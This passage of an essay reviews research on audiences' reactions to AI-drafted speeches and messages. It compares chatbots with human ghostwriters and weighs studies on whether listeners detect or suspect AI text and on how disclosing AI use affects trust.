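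An invented experience is a clearer wrong. The head teacher told parents she had lain awake over the school closure. If the chatbot made that up, she lied to them, perhaps without noticing, but if she had told it about those nights, it helped her phrase something true. Using a chatbot's words to express grief is harder to judge, because a widower may grieve deeply and still have no words of his own.

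Ideas and words are also hard to separate in practice. InsideHook's article describes Sarah Roth, who gave a toast at her sister's wedding from the point of view of the sister's dog. She insisted that "it was all my ideas first", but she took most of ChatGPT's five-minute speech verbatim and accepted its help with jokes. Her sister was delighted and confessed that she had used the chatbot to organise her vows. Some other people gave Roth odd looks when they heard she had used it. Blashki warns that people easily underestimate how much AI has helped them, so presenters may misjudge what they delegated.

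Audiences have even less information. Furze compares them to the listeners in an experiment by Elizabeth Newton in the 1990s, in which people tapped out the rhythm of a famous song for others to identify. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected half of the listeners to recognise it, but only 3 of 120 attempts succeeded. Similarly, a presenter who has rejected most of a chatbot's suggestions remembers work that the audience never saw.

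### Human ghostwriters as a test

Any account of why AI help damages trust also has to explain why audiences tolerate ghostwriters. Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, notes that Alexander Hamilton ghostwrote George Washington's Farewell Address, and that the White House hired its first speechwriter, Judson Welliver, in the 1920s. In 1961 the scholar Ernest Bormann still called ghostwriting a deception of the audience "akin to plagiarism". Three years later Don Oberdorfer of *The New York Times* asked whether ghostwritten speeches endangered democracy. The Professional Speechwriters Association's *From “Oratorical Inflation” … to Rhetorical Recession?* quotes his answer, "probably not". He thought debates and press conferences would expose a foolish speaker who had a good writer, and he worried more that the speeches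 would bore everyone.

Świątczak-Wasilewska examines three assumptions behind executive ghostwriting: that leaders are too busy to write, that a speechwriter is a specialist like an accountant, and that audiences know the speaker has help. A chatbot also saves time and supplies skill, so the first two assumptions justify using one almost as well as they justify hiring a speechwriter. The third is weaker, because wedding guests, for example, may not expect the speaker to have had any help. Audiences sometimes object to human ghostwriters too. Anderson reports that when the actor Millie Bobby Brown published a novel in 2023 written with a ghostwriter, one social media user told her she should be ashamed.

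People who hold the breach view but accept speechwriters have to claim that a hired writer's thought can stand in for the speaker's, while a chatbot's output can't. Murray's best evidence is the case of Terry Edmonds, a speechwriter for President Clinton who had experienced welfare growing up and disagreed with Clinton's Welfare Reform Act. Edmonds agonised, then wrote the speech for its signing to have a say in how Clinton explained it. In the Professional Speechwriters Association's *A speechwriter is not a tool*, Murray adds that a good speechwriter works out what the leader ought to say, whereas an AI tool offers to "fill in" what the leader is thinking.

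Edmonds did think hard about the people listening. But they came to hear Clinton, and Sid's complaint about authors who can't be bothered to write applies to a president as much as to a chatbot user. Murray's standard for weddings is stricter. The family wanted him to do the thinking, so a hired toast-writer would have let them down too. He also describes being unable to stand in for his dying father, who was too fuzzy-headed from his medication to write and asked him to draft replies to letters from family and friends. When Murray suggested a few warm lines, his father said angrily, "It's not what I'd write!"

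The difference depends heavily on how closely the speaker and the writer work together. A speechwriter for a Swedish prime minister told Świątczak-Wasilewska about "hours and hours of dialogue" with the speaker, but Oberdorfer found junior ghostwriters in Washington who rarely or never met the person they wrote for. An official who reads out a stranger's draft has probably put less thought into it than Budd puts into an article over a few hours with ChatGPT. Speechwriters also use chatbots. Justine Adelizzi, who replied to Murray's early post, compared ChatGPT to an intern whose rough attempts need a lot of work. Speechwriters still disagree about AI. In *On AI for Speechwriting*, by Reische, Murray and Kerrigan, Jim Reische questions Brent Kerrigan's prediction that AI will bring a golden age of speechwriting. The breach view therefore supports a distinction between a close human collaboration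 and a one-line prompt, but not between all hired writers and all chatbots.

Supporters of the label view have to say that no difference between speechwriters and chatbots matters. Speechwriters have legitimacy, meaning that people believe using them is proper by the norms of the setting, and chatbots don't have it yet. The worries about speechwriters in the 1960s fit this account, since speechwriters later became more widely accepted. But Świątczak-Wasilewska cites the scholar Tarver, who argued that most speeches would lose much of their effect if the speaker closed by thanking the speechwriter. This supports the claim that announcements do damage. It also suggests that prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation, because Tarver's example involves no AI.

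Chatbot users may not mention the help they got, just as a speechwriter's clients may not. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) describes people who claim authorship of AI-generated texts that they don't feel they own.

The delegation view explains ghostwriting best because it applies to both human and AI helpers. Weirich's examples of emotional outsourcing include a teenager whose mother writes an apology for them and a university that pays a freelancer to express sympathy. Budd says Barack Obama gave his speechwriter Ben Rhodes the argument, the structure and some favourite lines, then reworked the draft until it sounded like him. Under the delegation view, that is acceptable for a speech about healthcare whether Rhodes or a chatbot writes the draft. Human ghostwriters can also add experiences that never happened. Anderson notes that Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary,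 blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met Kim Jong Un.

One small experiment supports treating help from AI and help from a person alike. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports no significant difference between the two in how much effort people thought a friend had put into maintaining the relationship or in how satisfied they felt. About 200 people judged imagined gestures by a close friend, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and it did not involve speeches.

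A good speechwriter questions the speaker and looks for things "that only this one speaker could say", as one who wrote for a British prime minister put it. A chatbot given a one-line prompt has none of that material, and it may give many presenters the same phrases. *How to spot an AI wedding speech*, from the firm Great Speech Writing, describes Tom Tugendhat mocking how many fellow MPs begin speeches with "I rise to speak". Presenters can reduce this difference by giving the chatbot their own notes and stories, though by then they have done much of the thinking themselves.

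### The points in dispute

Evidence about audiences can show whether AI use weakens trust, but not whether using AI is morally wrong, since a speaker can cheat people who never find out. The three views lead to different expectations about trust.

- **Whether audiences notice.** If listeners often sense AI without being told, as Blashki believes his colleagues did, some of the damage comes before any announcement, and the label view is in trouble.
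- **What disclosure costs.** Webb-Davies's case for silence is stronger if honesty is expensive, but it also depends on how likely exposure is and how much worse it would be.
- **Why trust falls.** Listeners may take a lack of effort as a sign that the presenter doesn't care, which would suit the breach and delegation views. If they simply dislike AI, they should mark presenters down even for uses that took nothing from them.
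- **Which uses count.** The delegation view predicts a small penalty for corrected grammar and a large one for a generated eulogy. Similar penalties for both would count heavily against it.
- **Whether anything beyond ratings changes.** A congregation could rate its pastor as less sincere on a questionnaire and still find the sermon comforting, remember it and come back the following week.

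## Whether audiences notice or suspect AI when nobody tells them

Detection means telling AI work from human work when asked, while suspicion means wondering about AI without being asked. A listener who could pick out a chatbot's speech in a test may never think to try during a real one, and another may suspect every smooth speaker and usually be wrong. Researchers have mostly measured detection, because asking people about AI makes them suspicious. Suspicion matters at least as much for a presenter who doesn't mention AI, since few listeners will look for signs of it if the possibility hasn't occurred to them.

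### How well people can tell

Most people judge whether AI wrote a plain text about as accurately as they would by guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether people or AI had written personal profiles and similar texts. They were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent, and readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance. People who use chatbots for writing every day, however, identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away.

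In a web programming course at Aalto University in Finland, the instructor taught ten segments from AI-made slides and twelve from slides made without AI (Leinonen, Zhang and Hellas, 2026, *AI-Generated Slides*). The instructor matched the AI slides to the usual fonts and colours and could delete material from them. Students knew that some slides might come from AI, but not which. After each segment, they rated the slides from 1 (very bad) to 7 (excellent) and guessed their origin from 1 (definitely human) to 7 (definitely AI).

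Across 459 responses, students rated the quality of both kinds of slides 5.1 on average. Their average guess about AI use was 3.8 for the AI slides and 3.5 for the instructor's, a difference that could be due to chance. Students may have noticed AI use in the first two weeks, when the AI slides came from the coding assistant Cursor and the average guess was 4.1. Later in the course, the average for slides from a second assistant, Claude Code, was 3.5, the same as for the instructor's. But the Cursor and Claude Code slides covered different topics, and the same students rated many segments, so the 4.1 is weak evidence that students could spot Cursor's work.

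Students were more likely to guess that AI had made the slides when they thought the slides were poor. The correlation between perceived quality and guessing AI was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It was nearly as strong (−0.24) for slides the instructor had made. The instructor-made set that students suspected most had a fault that stopped code from displaying properly. The AI-made set they suspected least included the well-known Bobby Tables comic strip, which Leinonen and colleagues think made it seem human. Students may also have rated slides lower because they suspected AI, but the display fault suggests that poor quality caused at least some of the suspicion. Students may therefore be more likely to suspect AI when an instructor makes slides carelessly than when AI makes them and someone checks them carefully.

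People also struggle to notice AI when they know who is supposed to be speaking. For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues took questions and answers from thirty episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme where politicians and other public figures face a studio audience. They had ChatGPT answer the same questions in the style of each speaker, then asked 948 people in the UK how likely each answer was to have come from the person named.

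Participants found the imitations more authentic than the real answers. The effect was medium-sized when they saw one answer at a time (d = 0.66) and small when they compared the two side by side (d = 0.22). They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong speaker, so they weren't simply accepting any answer with a name on it. They judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from what the speaker had really said, but this made little difference to how authentic the imitations seemed.

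The comparison put the real speakers at a disadvantage because they had answered on the spot and participants read their answers as transcripts. The speakers said "I think" far more often than ChatGPT did, and their answers were less coherent and less relevant to the question. Some participants pointed out that the speakers had no time to prepare. A prepared speech would probably have compared better with ChatGPT's answers. Still, readers who expect a politician to be articulate may find a chatbot's tidier answer more typical of that politician than the politician's own answer.

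### Whether people wonder at all

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what readers think when nobody mentions AI. In November 2024 they asked 647 US adults to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the version, Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a stranger applying to be a nanny, an applicant for a data analyst job, or a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, each about 230 words long, and the researchers barely edited them. The invitation and instructions did not mention AI.

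After showing the email, Zhu and Molnar randomly assigned participants to four information conditions. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and thoughtfulness. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that zero was the average for everyone who read the same email.

| Condition | What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
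|---|---|---|
| Human | Alex wrote every word without a chatbot | 0.39 |
| No information | Nothing | 0.43 |
| Uncertain | Either Alex or a chatbot wrote all of it, and they could not know which | 0.13 |
| AI | A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between the human and AI conditions was very large (d = 1.69), so these readers cared who had written the email. But readers with no information rated Alex about as highly as those who knew that Alex had written it, with a tiny difference (d = 0.07) that was well within what chance would produce.

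Zhu and Molnar compare these ratings with what a doubtful reader should give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sender earns 5.5 out of 7 for a message that the reader knows to be human and 3.5 for one that the reader knows to be AI's. A reader who thinks that 40 per cent of such messages come from AI should give a weighted average of the two:

0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.7

Readers' ratings can be used to estimate how strongly they suspected AI. In the uncertain condition, the real ratings imply that readers put the chance of AI authorship at 19.4 per cent, which would correspond to a rating of about 5.1 on the invented scale. Readers with no information would have given 5.5, the same as if they had no doubt at all. Even at the edge of the 95 per cent confidence interval, their ratings imply a chance of only about 6 per cent.

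The formula assumes that people reduce their ratings in proportion to their doubts. Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that people may instead give a sender the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation would be worse than being fooled. If so, readers doubted more than their ratings imply. But merely mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the ratings, so many of the readers who were given no information had probably not thought about it.

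Zhu and Molnar call even the uncertain readers' impressions overly positive, noting that 46 per cent of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. This part of their argument is weaker, because someone who used a chatbot for one message may have written fifty others alone, and may have used it only to edit that one. Only about 14 per cent used chatbots for messages at least every other day. A 19 per cent chance that AI wrote all of a given email could well be too high.

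Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the researchers repeated the test seven months later with 654 new participants. This time the messages were a social media post about a summer internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and an online dating profile. Readers who were told nothing about AI use again formed the same impression of the sender as they would have of a human writer, and assumed just as much mental effort. Chatbots had become more familiar by then, but suspicion had not visibly increased.

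*Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, an article by Molnar reprinted by Katie Couric Media, reports that people who used AI at least every other day still assumed a human writer, like everyone else, when nobody told them about the AI use. This surprised Molnar. When they did know, they penalised the sender slightly less than others did. Other evidence shows that people who write with chatbots every day can recognise AI text when they know to look for it, so heavy users seem to have a skill that they seldom apply to ordinary messages.

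The results support the label view on one important point, since the penalty appeared only when readers learned, or at least considered, that AI might be involved. But the evidence comes from imagined messages, with nothing at stake for the reader and no chance to reply. Zhu and Molnar also tested only messages written entirely by AI.

### How unnoticed help changes the impression

AI can change what people think of a presenter even if nobody notices it was used. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, a few bullet points or just a number showing how far the writer agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017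 people read the paragraphs, without being told about any AI use, and described the writer of each one.

On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. They also seemed friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. Readers rated the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. They also imagined a more privileged writer. AI help raised the odds that readers placed the writer in a higher education bracket more than fivefold, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker about fourfold.

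The changes were smaller, but still present, when the AI model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. They were larger for people whose own writing made a weaker impression. For example, writers who had seemed unusually unsure of themselves gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. A nervous speaker might welcome this, but an audience that hears several AI-assisted speakers may find it harder to tell which of them are sure of their case.

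The researchers then measured trust with real money. They gave 802 new readers 20p in each of four rounds and let them send any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The readers understood that the writer would receive three times the amount sent and could choose how much to return. On average, they sent 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. The difference was 0.58p when AI had barely changed the impression a writer made and 2.49p when it had changed that impression a lot. In a separate test, AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions slightly more than human ones did.

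Unnoticed AI use can increase trust, at least at first. But it can do so by making presenters sound more certain, and perhaps more extreme, than they will when they take questions afterwards. A councillor who mildly favours a bypass could give a speech that makes her sound fully committed, then have to explain to disappointed supporters why she is open to a compromise.

Presenters may not prevent this by checking the text. Writers generally disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, warnings about the distortions did not reliably change either figure. Telling the AI model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help either. The researchers halved the exaggeration by generating several drafts and selecting the one closest to the writer's position,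 but fewer writers preferred the result because it also made them seem less clear and confident. Röttger and colleagues note that writers might edit more carefully when more depends on the text, as a politician presumably would before a major speech.

### Where suspicion appears

Years before ChatGPT, some researchers expected widespread suspicion. In the first of three experiments in *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed 389 Americans ten Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Some participants believed the hosts had written the profiles, and the rest believed an AI system had generated them all. Both groups gave the hosts an average trust rating of 66.6 out of 100.

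In the other two experiments, participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and people had written the rest. They trusted hosts less when a profile was labeled as AI-written or when they suspected that it was. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans hidden among real ones in *Blade Runner*. Participants also tended to suspect the same profiles, although AI had written none of them, which suggests that they shared a mistaken idea of how machines write.

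The Replicant Effect probably occurs only when people are conscious of reading a mixture of human and AI text, as they were when Jakesch and colleagues told them about it. Everyone now reads such a mixture, but Zhu and Molnar's readers showed little sign of the effect until the researchers mentioned AI.

Asking people directly whether AI was used makes them consider the possibility. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked people to assess press releases by fictional freelance writers and to say whether AI had generated each one. They said it definitely or probably had in 35 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the group of freelancers. Those who did not suspect AI put their likelihood of hiring the writer at around 75 out of 100, while those who strongly suspected it put it at about 40. That gap may exaggerate the effect of suspicion, because the researchers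 did not assign suspicion at random. A poor press release could have caused both the suspicion and the reluctance to hire, much as poor slides made students guess AI.

Book reviews show what readers say when no researcher has asked. Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars from Amazon's bestseller lists in early 2026 and used an AI model to find those that mentioned suspected AI authorship. Only 4.4 per cent of the reviews mentioned it. The share was 35.1 per cent (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, compared with 5.7 per cent for gardening books and 1 per cent for books on programming languages. The rate was about 3 per cent outside the generative AI category. All of these reviewers were dissatisfied, so the rate among ordinary readers is probably lower, although some may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

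Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently cited specific evidence, such as an author who apparently did not exist or passages that looked like pasted chatbot answers. Dibia treats accusations backed by this kind of evidence as a stronger sign that AI was involved. Speakers may face both kinds of accusation. A bored listener might call a dull talk AI-generated without meaning it literally, but the people who shared Bill Oliver's speech could quote a chatbot's own sentence as evidence.

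The reviews also suggest that a talk about AI may attract more suspicion than the same speaker's talk on another subject. The topic itself may make people think of AI use, or books about generative AI may contain more AI text, which would justify their readers' suspicion. Dibia's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

De Vos (2026), in *The rise of AI suspicion*, interviews the computer scientist Jaron Mink, who with colleagues analysed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two Reddit forums where people try to work out whether images, videos and text are real. These forums are busy, but people join them because they are already suspicious. Dibia's reviews come from a single period, and Zhu and Molnar found no change over seven months. There is good evidence that suspicion is strong in certain places, but not yet that ordinary audiences are becoming more suspicious.

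People think that others in general use AI. Setionago (2026) reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that people expected others to use AI communication tools more than they would themselves. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed, on average, that 42 per cent of Americans had at some time used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but they didn't apply this belief to Alex.

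### False accusations

Teachers are among the people most alert to AI. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance in universities can easily "slide into full-on paranoia", with some instructors seeing AI in writing that may be entirely human. He pointed to a growing number of lawsuits against colleges by students who had failed courses or been expelled on suspicion of using AI. He thinks academics may live in a bubble, which is partly why he wanted to study everyday messages.

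People may be accused of using AI only because they write in a certain style, like Jenny Campbell, the Reddit user whom others took for a chatbot. Experiments by Kadoma and colleagues suggest that suspicion also depends on who the writer seems to be. Participants suspected men in 42 per cent of cases and women in 35 per cent, even though the men's and women's press releases did not differ systematically. They also suspected freelancers with East Asian names in 42 per cent of cases and those with White American names in 35 per cent, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. The researchers found no reliable difference between Black and White freelancers.

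A speaker wrongly accused of using AI may find the charge hard to disprove. Old drafts help, but a critic can say the speaker copied those from AI too, and detection software makes mistakes. A presenter who improvised or worked from a few notes may have no drafts. Answering questions well is more persuasive, but it does not prove who chose the words.

### An audience that knows the speaker

Blind tests remove many of the cues that people in a room can use to detect AI. Colleagues know how a speaker usually talks, which jokes she would never make and whether a story about her grandfather can be true. They can also hear her stumble over a word she would not have chosen. Grant Blashki's colleagues may have recognised a chatbot's work from such cues at the retirement party he described.

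Familiarity with the speakers did not help much in the *Question Time* study. Participants who knew the speakers very well rated the answers in almost the same pattern as the whole sample, although Herbold and colleagues had too few of them to detect a small difference. Adding the speaker's biography did not make the real answers seem more authentic than the imitations either. However, these participants knew the speakers as public figures, and a congregation that has listened to the same pastor every Sunday for ten years has far more to compare a new sermon with.

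People may also be less likely to suspect AI use by someone they know. Zhu and Molnar's participants thought that 34 per cent of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever used a chatbot for messages, compared with 42 per cent of the general public. If people trust those they know not to use AI, the listeners best placed to notice an odd phrase may also be the most likely to blame it on nerves or a borrowed quotation.

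Speech also hides some clues, because listeners can't see the formatting that gives away some AI text or go back to check a suspicious sentence. Oliver's fellow legislators did not visibly react when he read out the chatbot's line. They may not have been listening closely, or they may have noticed and stayed polite. Reddit users spotted it at once, but they could replay a short clip chosen by someone who already knew what was in it.

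Molnar advises phoning, leaving a voicemail or speaking in person to make a personal message seem heartfelt. That makes sense for a private apology, which few people would read from a script. It helps less with a formal speech, where the audience expects the speaker to have notes and can't tell who wrote them.

An experiment could test this by having a lecturer or pastor give both self-written and AI-drafted talks to people who have known them for years. Researchers would first ask listeners for general impressions, to see whether anyone mentioned AI unprompted, and then ask them to guess which talks AI had drafted. The Aalto study came close, but its students knew from the start that AI might be involved, and the instructor still supplied the explanations and live coding. The students didn't reliably notice when a familiar teacher used AI-made slides, but it is much easier to use such slides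 unnoticed than to deliver a chatbot's words as one's own.

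## What it costs to admit AI use, and what it costs to be found out

Listeners rarely suspect AI use unless something prompts them, so a presenter who has used it can often say nothing and keep their good opinion. If she tells them, they may think less of her at once, but they may think even less of her if she stays silent and someone else tells them later. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly for managers, teachers, public bodies and news outlets rather than people giving talks.

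### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all 13, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI for a task than in those who didn't. Depending on the experiment, they judged a supervisor, a subordinate, a professor, an analyst, a creative worker or an investment fund. The participants included students, hiring managers and legal analysts as well as members of the public. The tasks ranged from routine emails and job application letters to tax refund estimates, advertisements and graphic design, according to *I Use AI at Work*, the researchers' own summary for EGADE, a Mexican business school.

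*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less. In the grading experiment, some students instead heard that a teaching assistant had done the marking. Glessmer (2025), a lecturer, notes on her blog that students trusted the teacher less for using AI than for using the assistant, so they weren't objecting only to the teacher handing work over. This fits poorly with the small Ohio State University experiment on friendship, in which help from AI and help from a person had similar effects.

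Percentage falls in a rating are awkward to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. A drop from 5.0 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 16 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would be 4.0 and 3.2, a drop of 20 per cent.

The same researchers, Schilke and Reimann, later asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague (*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, 2026). Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Mean trust in the director was 2.38 among those who saw the ChatGPT draft and 2.81 among the others, which is 15 per cent lower and a medium-sized effect (d = 0.46). The falls of 16 to 20 per cent may also be medium-sized effects if people's ratings varied about as much. With so few participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval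 for d is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.87. The participants had also never met the director, and Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that the result may not carry over to established relationships.

Softer wording did not remove the penalty in the 2025 experiments. According to Ober, ratings still fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output. They also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not participants already knew about the AI use. A presenter therefore can't count on avoiding the penalty, even if the audience knows that the organisers made her disclose.

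In another comparison, Glessmer reports that people trusted someone who disclosed AI use even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate still penalised disclosure, but less. EGADE reports that frequent AI use made no clear difference, but Molnar found that frequent users penalised email senders slightly less. An audience at a software conference might therefore be a little more lenient with a speaker than an audience at a town hall.

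The researchers found that being exposed by a third party damaged trust more than disclosing one's own AI use. Schilke told Ober that exposure is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), he and Reimann suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. But everyone in their exposure condition learned about the AI use, whereas many real presenters never get caught.

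### Early and late disclosure in health messages

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of disclosing AI use early and of having it discovered later in the same experiment. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 US adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had not used AI to make them.

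One group saw the posts with no mention of AI, and another saw a badge and caption denying its use. Two more groups saw a badge and caption stating that AI had either edited or generated each post. The last group rated the plain posts, then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

Early disclosure lowered message credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.22), but the posts still scored around 6. Participants who saw an early disclosure also did worse on two factual questions about each post. The badge itself probably didn't distract them, because a badge that looked the same but denied AI use had no such effect.

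Long and colleagues describe the loss as 17 per cent less knowledge of the content, which sounds larger than it was. Their model estimates the odds of a correct answer, and its coefficient of −0.19 means that early disclosure cut those odds by about 17 per cent:

e^(−0.19) ≈ 0.83

Participants got 6.3 of the eight questions right on average, which is 79 per cent, or odds of about 3.8 to 1. Reducing those odds by 17 per cent gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76 per cent, so the typical loss was about a quarter of one question. That could still matter to a health agency with millions of followers, but a lecturer would struggle to notice it in a class of thirty.

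Late disclosure lowered the CDC's own trustworthiness by 0.50 points more than early disclosure did, or about a third of a standard deviation. Disclosure in general lowered it by 0.18 points, yet according to the paper's discussion, early disclosure had no effect on source credibility. Both can be true if the general figure includes the people who learned late, since their much larger drop would account for most of it.

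The CDC seemed more transparent when it disclosed its AI use early than when the news came late, but not clearly more transparent than when it said nothing. Denying AI use had no clear advantage over silence either. An agency that says nothing about its AI use and isn't found out does about as well as one that didn't use AI.

The late condition changed more than the timing. Participants read that journalists had found out and that the CDC had deliberately kept quiet, and they rated the agency right afterwards. An agency that came forward on its own a week later might do better. Neither this experiment nor the published accounts of Schilke and Reimann's work show how a late confession compares with exposure by someone else. Bill Oliver's case doesn't either, because he made his statement only after the clip had spread.

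### How much to say, and in what words

A short notice may reduce trust less than a full explanation, even though audiences ask for the explanation. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Each person read four articles without a disclosure and then eight with one. Some saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The others saw a paragraph describing what AI had done, with a note that human editors had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

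Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, which gave a trust score from 3 to 15. They could also spend a token to see an article's source, and after every four articles they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
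| Would subscribe (%) | 50 | 44 | 28 |
| Checked the source (% of articles) | 31 | 42 | 46 |

The one-line notice did not measurably reduce trust. Detailed disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 but made no difference to trust in political ones. About five people out of 18 subscribed instead of nine, so the large drop in subscriptions reflects the choices of only a few people. The drop was statistically significant only when AI had written most of the article.

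The extra source-checking is harder to interpret. Asked why they had spent tokens, more participants mentioned interest in the topic (22) than trust (19). A listener who looks up a speaker's figures after hearing that AI helped find them may be doing what an honest speaker would want.

Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Prajod and colleagues also excluded six people who missed a disclosure despite instructions to read it, so the results describe 34 attentive readers. Of these, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure, which did worst, and 11 preferred the single line. Eight of those 11 suggested a short notice with more detail for anyone who wanted it. A speaker could do this by putting one sentence on the opening slide and offering to explain afterwards.

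The wording of a disclosure matters as well as its length. *Are all uses of AI created equal* (2026), by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider, compared labels for AI use. Readers found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News*. Knowing more about AI influenced their judgements less than the researchers had expected.

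In the CDC experiment, however, the label "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", and the estimate was slightly worse. A single word on a social media badge is easy to overlook. Long and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, who found that most people take an "AI-generated" label on a headline to mean that no human was involved. When Altay and Gilardi gave readers a definition that made clear AI's role was limited, the penalty disappeared.

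Schilke and Reimann's results seem to contradict this, since trust fell even when people had used AI only to proofread. But they compared a mild disclosure with no disclosure, while Merle and his colleagues compared one label with another. An "AI-assisted" label can be better than an "AI-generated" one and still worse than no label. The type of judgement may matter too, because Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person, while Altay and Gilardi asked about headlines.

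Political advertisers do not choose the wording of their AI disclaimers. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, working with practitioners from both parties, tested a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes two versions with the same script, one made without AI-generated content and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Each viewer saw one version, with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions from moment to moment.

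Approval fell sharply when an advertisement carried an AI disclaimer, even if it contained nothing made by AI. Viewers also paid closer attention. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust more, while many people missed those in small type. Viewers who knew more about technology reacted less strongly.

The foundation belongs to the trade body of the people who make such advertisements, and its spokeswoman used the findings to criticise the rules. Campaigns & Elections doesn't report the number of viewers or the size of the fall. Still, the basic result agrees with independent research. The word "manipulated" probably contributed to the fall, since it suggests deceit, and a neutral sentence about AI help might have hurt the candidate less. The foundation chose the "manipulated" wording because it was the most generic that state laws require, so some campaigns have to use something similar.

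### A small average and some large penalties

Some of these penalties are medium-sized, but meta-analyses tend to find small ones. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 41 effect sizes from 31 studies of news with an AI or a human label. They found that the AI label lowered both source and message credibility by a small but statistically significant amount. An earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024), also found a small negative effect on credibility.

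Licenji and Hoxha (2026) seem to disagree in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*. They reviewed 47 studies of AI in news and found that most of the usable comparisons showed no difference between AI and human authorship. Only ten studies covered disclosure labels or statements, and their results were also mostly null or mixed. But the review counted results without pooling them, and small studies often miss small effects. Half of the studies that reported their size had about 336 participants or fewer. If the true penalty were 0.2 standard deviations everywhere and each study divided 336 people into two groups, only about 45 per cent of the studies would find a statistically significant difference.

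The penalty also varies a lot between settings. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI labels, covers 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. The studies date from 2002 to 2023, and most concern products, services and decisions, not communication. The average effect is d = −0.21 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true effect would probably fall, is far wider, from −1.20 to 0.78.

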